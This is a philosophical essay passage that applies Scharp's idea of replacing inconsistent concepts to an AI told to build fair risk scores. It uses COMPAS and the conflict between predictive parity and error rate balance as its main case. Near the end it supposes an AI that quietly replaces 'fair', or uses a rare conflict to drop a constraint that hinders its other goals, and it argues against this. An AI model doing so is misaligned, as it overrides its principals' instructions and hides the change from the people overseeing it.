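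In a footnote, Greenough goes further and suggests that truth never obeyed T-Out. People would then need to revise only their beliefs about the concept, not the concept itself. Scharp's objections to changing the concept do not apply to this suggestion, and he too thinks that some instances of T-Out are false. But if T-Out was never part of the concept, Greenough needs another explanation of why a speaker who calls a sentence true and then denies it seems to mean something else by "true". He could say, as Eklund does, that speakers find the principle too obvious for anyone to deny.

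## What does the case suggest for an AI that finds a human value concept inconsistent?

Suppose a court system tells an AI to make its risk scores fair. The AI collects the principles people rely on when they call a score fair, and proves that no score it could build would satisfy all of them. It cannot carry out the instruction as people understand it, but it still has to produce scores. It could follow one principle and ignore the others, or stop and ask. It could also replace the concept it was given with several consistent ones, as Scharp did with truth.

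Scharp told Grossi that he considers the concepts of goodness, value and freedom inconsistent, like truth. He added that no single method of replacement would work for all of them, because people use them for different purposes.

Two recent works on AI come close to this problem, but neither applies Scharp's proposal to an AI's values, so applying it there is an argument by analogy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports a complaint that developers who aim at harmlessness define it in vague and internally inconsistent ways, though the fault may lie in their definitions rather than in the concept of harm. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) use conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of concepts, to choose between measures of fairness. They cite Scharp's book only in passing, as an example of work on truth.

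### When the AI's model of the world changes

An AI's goal can stop making sense even if the concept behind it is sound. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents that have a model of the world, or ontology, and a utility function that gives each state in the model a number. If such an agent adopts a better model, the old states may be missing from it, and the agent can no longer tell which outcomes to prefer, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

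De Blanc proposes translating the goal using a function φ that matches each state of the new model with the states of the old one that behave most like it. If U is the old utility function, the agent can value a new state x at U(φ(x)). He also requires the translation to change almost nothing when the two models are nearly alike, much as Scharp wants the successor concepts to agree with the old concept in ordinary cases.

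De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. De Blanc's program matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end. He admits that the method is ad hoc, covers only a certain class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones.

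Translating a goal into a new model of the world requires a definite utility function, and an inconsistent concept does not provide one. If one principle implies that an outcome is fair and another implies that it is not, an accurate translation carries the conflict into the new model. An agent can also face a change of model and an inconsistent concept at the same time. When physicists gave up Newton's mechanics, they changed their model of the world and also split one concept of mass into two. An agent with a goal about mass would have had to translate the goal and decide which successor concept to use.

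A value can also split because circumstances change. In an example from *The Specification Trap* (2025), developers train an AI to value transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once AI systems can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation may not be accurate, and the original training does not distinguish clarity from accuracy. More training data will not help if people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. But the developers' principles need not have conflicted, since the developers may have had no reason to separate clarity from accuracy while the two went together. Fairness in risk scores is closer to Scharp's problem, because people already use the criteria that conflict.

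### Two criteria for a fair risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their facts right and that they were using different criteria:

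- **Predictive parity:** among people with a high-risk rating, the same proportion reoffends in each group. This proportion is the positive predictive value, PPV.
- **Error rate balance:** the groups have the same false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and the same false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of reoffenders without one.

Let p be a group's base rate, the proportion of its members who reoffend. The four quantities are then related by an identity:

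FPR = (p/(1−p)) × ((1−PPV)/PPV) × (1−FNR)

To see where it comes from, suppose the score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
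| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 12.9% |

The score is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but a non-reoffender in Group A is more than twice as likely to receive a high-risk rating. Removing this gap would make the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups, unless the score never gave a non-reoffender a high-risk rating.

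In the data on COMPAS, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate had been equal for both groups, these base rates would have made the false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was wider, partly because the false-negative rate was lower for black defendants. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk. Some critics preferred a cutoff of 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance there too.

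### A strict and a lenient successor to "fair"

An AI that followed Scharp's pattern might introduce two concepts, calling a score strictly fair if it meets both criteria and leniently fair if it meets at least one.

The strict concept keeps the inferences from fairness to each criterion, so anyone who calls a score strictly fair is committed to saying it meets both criteria. The lenient concept keeps the inferences from either criterion to fairness. In much the same way, descending truth keeps T-Out and ascending truth keeps T-In. Every strictly fair score is leniently fair, just as every descending true sentence is ascending true. A score that is only leniently fair corresponds to an unsafe sentence.

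ProPublica showed that COMPAS is not strictly fair, and Northpointe showed that it is leniently fair. With this distinction, both sides can accept both results and argue instead about which criterion matters more when a judge sets bail.

The two concepts work much less well as goals. If the base rates differ, a score that makes any false-positive errors cannot be strictly fair. An AI told to build a strictly fair score would almost always fail, and the concept would not help it choose between the scores it could build.

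Lenient fairness, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. Suppose the AI tosses a coin for each defendant and gives a high-risk rating for heads. The expected false-positive and false-negative rates are 50% in every group, so the coin has error rate balance and is leniently fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give a similar example, in which an employer picks staff by lottery. The lottery gives each group the same chance of a job but seems far from fair, because it ignores applicants' merits.

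Allowing small differences could make the strict concept more useful. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Bell and colleagues examined 18 real datasets and found many models that came close to meeting supposedly incompatible criteria. In the example above, if we kept the false-negative rate at 30% in both groups and let the PPV be 75% in Group A and 65% in Group B, the false-positive rates would be about 23% and 16%. No measure would differ by more than ten percentage points, whereas the false-positive rates originally differed by 17. But the arithmetic does not guarantee that anyone can build such a score from real data. Someone also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and whether a ten-point difference in PPV matters as much as a ten-point difference in false-positive rates.

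### Is "fair" an inconsistent concept?

The identity proves that two statistical criteria conflict. Whether this makes the concept of fairness inconsistent depends on how the criteria relate to that concept.

If each criterion is only a necessary condition for fairness, the concept is merely unsatisfiable when base rates differ. We could say without contradiction that no realistic score is fair, just as we can say that nothing is a round square. Dai and Xiao call a set of measures of the same value inconsistent if no model can satisfy them all, apart from trivial cases, but in Scharp's terms such a set is only unsatisfiable.

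An inconsistent concept would need rules more like those for "rable". For example, "fair" might apply to any score with predictive parity and disapply to any score without error rate balance. COMPAS would then be both fair and not fair. As with "rable", the rules would clash only because of a fact about the world, in this case the difference in base rates.

"Fair" probably does not have such rules, because the two criteria do not seem to pass Scharp's test for constitutive principles. Suppose someone says, "The score is fair, although its false-positive rates differ." Many listeners would disagree, but few would suspect that the speaker meant something different by "fair". Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

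Constitutive principles can also vary between speakers. Perhaps predictive parity is constitutive of "fair" for Northpointe's defenders, and error rate balance is constitutive of it for Northpointe's critics. The two groups would then be using one word for two different concepts, each of them consistent. So an AI could not establish Scharp's diagnosis by mathematics alone. It would also have to find out how people use the word, and whether the same people hold both principles.

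Dai and Xiao accept the conflict but deny that it is a defect. They compare "fair" to "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word for things that resemble one another in various ways but have no feature common to all of them. Each measure captures part of what people mean by "fair", so they would keep all the measures and train models on them jointly. Developers who dropped a measure would neglect the people who understand fairness that way. For instance, people in individualist cultures tend to favour equity, while people in collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need.

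This proposal keeps information that lenient fairness loses, namely which criterion a score meets. But a court with all the measures still has to choose a score. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make this objection to reports that simply list every measure.

They recommend starting from why it is valuable to have the concept in a particular setting. In some simulations, a bank that lent to two groups at equal rates left the poorer group worse off, because many people in that group could not repay their loans. If we give priority to the worst off, as the political philosopher John Rawls did, the bank should concentrate on avoiding false positives, which here are loans to people who will default. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may matter more, because they leave people without treatment.

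Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also ask when it makes sense to split a concept. Splitting responsibility for a self-driving car's accident into causal and moral responsibility reflects a real difference, because someone can have either without the other, whereas splitting justice by the first letter of a procedure's name does not. By this standard, separating predictive parity from error rate balance is reasonable. Predictive parity concerns what a judge can infer from a rating, and error rate balance concerns how often the score is wrong for people who will or will not reoffend. Strict and lenient fairness only combine these two criteria and have no separate purpose. An AI that wanted better technical terms than "fair" could name each criterion, as statisticians already do.

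### Where the analogy with truth breaks down

"Fair" meets only some of Scharp's conditions for replacing a concept. It may not be inconsistent. The conflict between its criteria does interfere with its use, since nobody can follow an instruction to meet both. But its successors, strict and lenient fairness, cannot replace it in that use, because they can describe scores but are little help in choosing one.

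Ascending and descending truth agree on nearly every sentence, but strict and lenient fairness would disagree in many ordinary cases. They agree only when a score meets both criteria or neither, and groups often have different base rates. Even with equal base rates, a score could have predictive parity without error rate balance. Its PPV could be 70% in both groups while it missed 30% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other.

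Keeping the old word is also riskier for a value concept than for truth. Ordinary speakers lose nothing if semanticists say "ascending true" and "descending true" among themselves. But if an AI calls a score "fair" and means only "leniently fair", a judge may assume that the score's error rates are equal. The AI would have to say which criterion the score meets whenever it meets only one.

Any replacement for truth or fairness loses something. No consistent device lets us endorse everything we can prove, and no realistic score can meet both criteria when base rates differ. The loss affects a few odd sentences in the case of truth, but it affects people in the case of fairness. Chouldechova shows this with a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. The difference between the groups in non-reoffenders' average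 penalty is the gap between the two penalties times the gap between the false-positive rates. If the penalties are 24 months apart in the example above, non-reoffenders in Group A serve on average about four months longer than those in Group B.

People also disagree about what a value is for. Scharp could point to a job that linguists already give to truth and ask whether ascending and descending truth do it without contradiction. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the concept of fairness is mainly for guiding how people treat one another and promoting harmony and trust. One might object that a fair rule has to protect an unpopular person even if this upsets everyone else. Studying how people use the word would not settle what fairness should be for, because a concept's actual function may be a bad one. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine, for example, a society that uses the concept of justice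 to punish marginalised groups more harshly. An AI therefore cannot show that its replacement concepts do the job of fairness until people have answered the moral question of what that job is.

The work also grows with each value that the AI replaces. Scharp told Grossi that replacing three concepts might produce fifteen, and that someone would have to decide how all of them interact. He thought the extra concepts would make philosophy richer, but they are less welcome in a system that is already making decisions about bail or loans.

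### Who may authorise a replacement?

A specialist in semantics can adopt Scharp's new words or ignore them. But if an AI working for a court or a bank replaced "fair", it would apply the replacement to people who had no part in the choice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes the related point that designers have to choose between interpretations of a value and need to remember that the choice has consequences.

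Greenough observes that if philosophers replaced concepts such as responsibility and right, they would pass the replacements on to legal theory, not to science. Scharp agrees that some subjects pass from philosophy to fields like law. This suggests that legislatures and courts should make the decisions about risk scores in sentencing. Laws in Pennsylvania and Virginia, for example, already permit the scores if the sentence stays within accepted guidelines.

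There is a good case for letting an AI propose successors. Any score it builds will fall short on at least one criterion. If it has found the conflict and doesn't mention it, it has chosen which criterion to give up without telling people. A proposal could name the conflicting principles, give examples like the table above, and compare what each option would give up. People can check such a proposal, since the identity takes only a few steps of arithmetic. An AI could also help with work that Scharp considers necessary but unfinished, such as cataloguing which combinations of principles are consistent. The proposal would be useful even if "fair" turned out not to be an inconsistent concept, because the criteria would still conflict.

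Letting the AI adopt successor concepts without asking is much harder to justify. It may have misdiagnosed the concept, and the people who gave the instruction could correct it, perhaps by explaining that they only cared about one of the criteria. If Scharp is right that goodness, value and freedom are inconsistent concepts, an AI allowed to replace any value it found inconsistent could also replace most of the values people care about. It might use a conflict in a few rare cases as grounds for dropping a constraint that hindered its other goals.

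Replacing a value secretly would be worse than replacing it openly. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), misalignment arises whenever someone gives an AI the wrong objectives, or the AI and the people it acts for have different information. If an AI didn't announce that it had replaced fairness, people would keep asking for fairness without knowing that they were getting something else.

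*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles. An AI that finds a value concept inconsistent might predict that people would, on reflection, endorse the concepts it would replace it with. But the prediction could be wrong, and acting on it would deprive people of the chance to object.

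Scharp does not ask the public for permission to use new words. An AI can reasonably do the same, as another specialist, if it uses the new concepts only to analyse scores, because its instructions stay the same. It needs permission when a new concept changes what it aims at or what it describes to other people as fair.

Waiting for permission also has a drawback, because a bank has to decide on loans today and the authorities may disagree for years. People could reduce the delay by giving some instructions in advance. De Blanc suggests that programmers could have an agent's goal translated into many possible models before they turn the agent on. Similarly, legislators could specify which criterion takes priority in a conflict, how large a gap they will accept, and when the AI must stop and ask.

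No one can foresee every conflict, so in the remaining cases the AI can keep using "fair" where the criteria agree. Where they disagree, it can report both results and leave the decision to the people responsible for it. Scharp likewise lets people keep using "true" wherever the difference between ascending and descending truth is negligible. The policy is easier to apply to fairness because anyone with data on both groups can calculate whether a score meets each criterion, while speakers cannot always tell whether a sentence is paradoxical.
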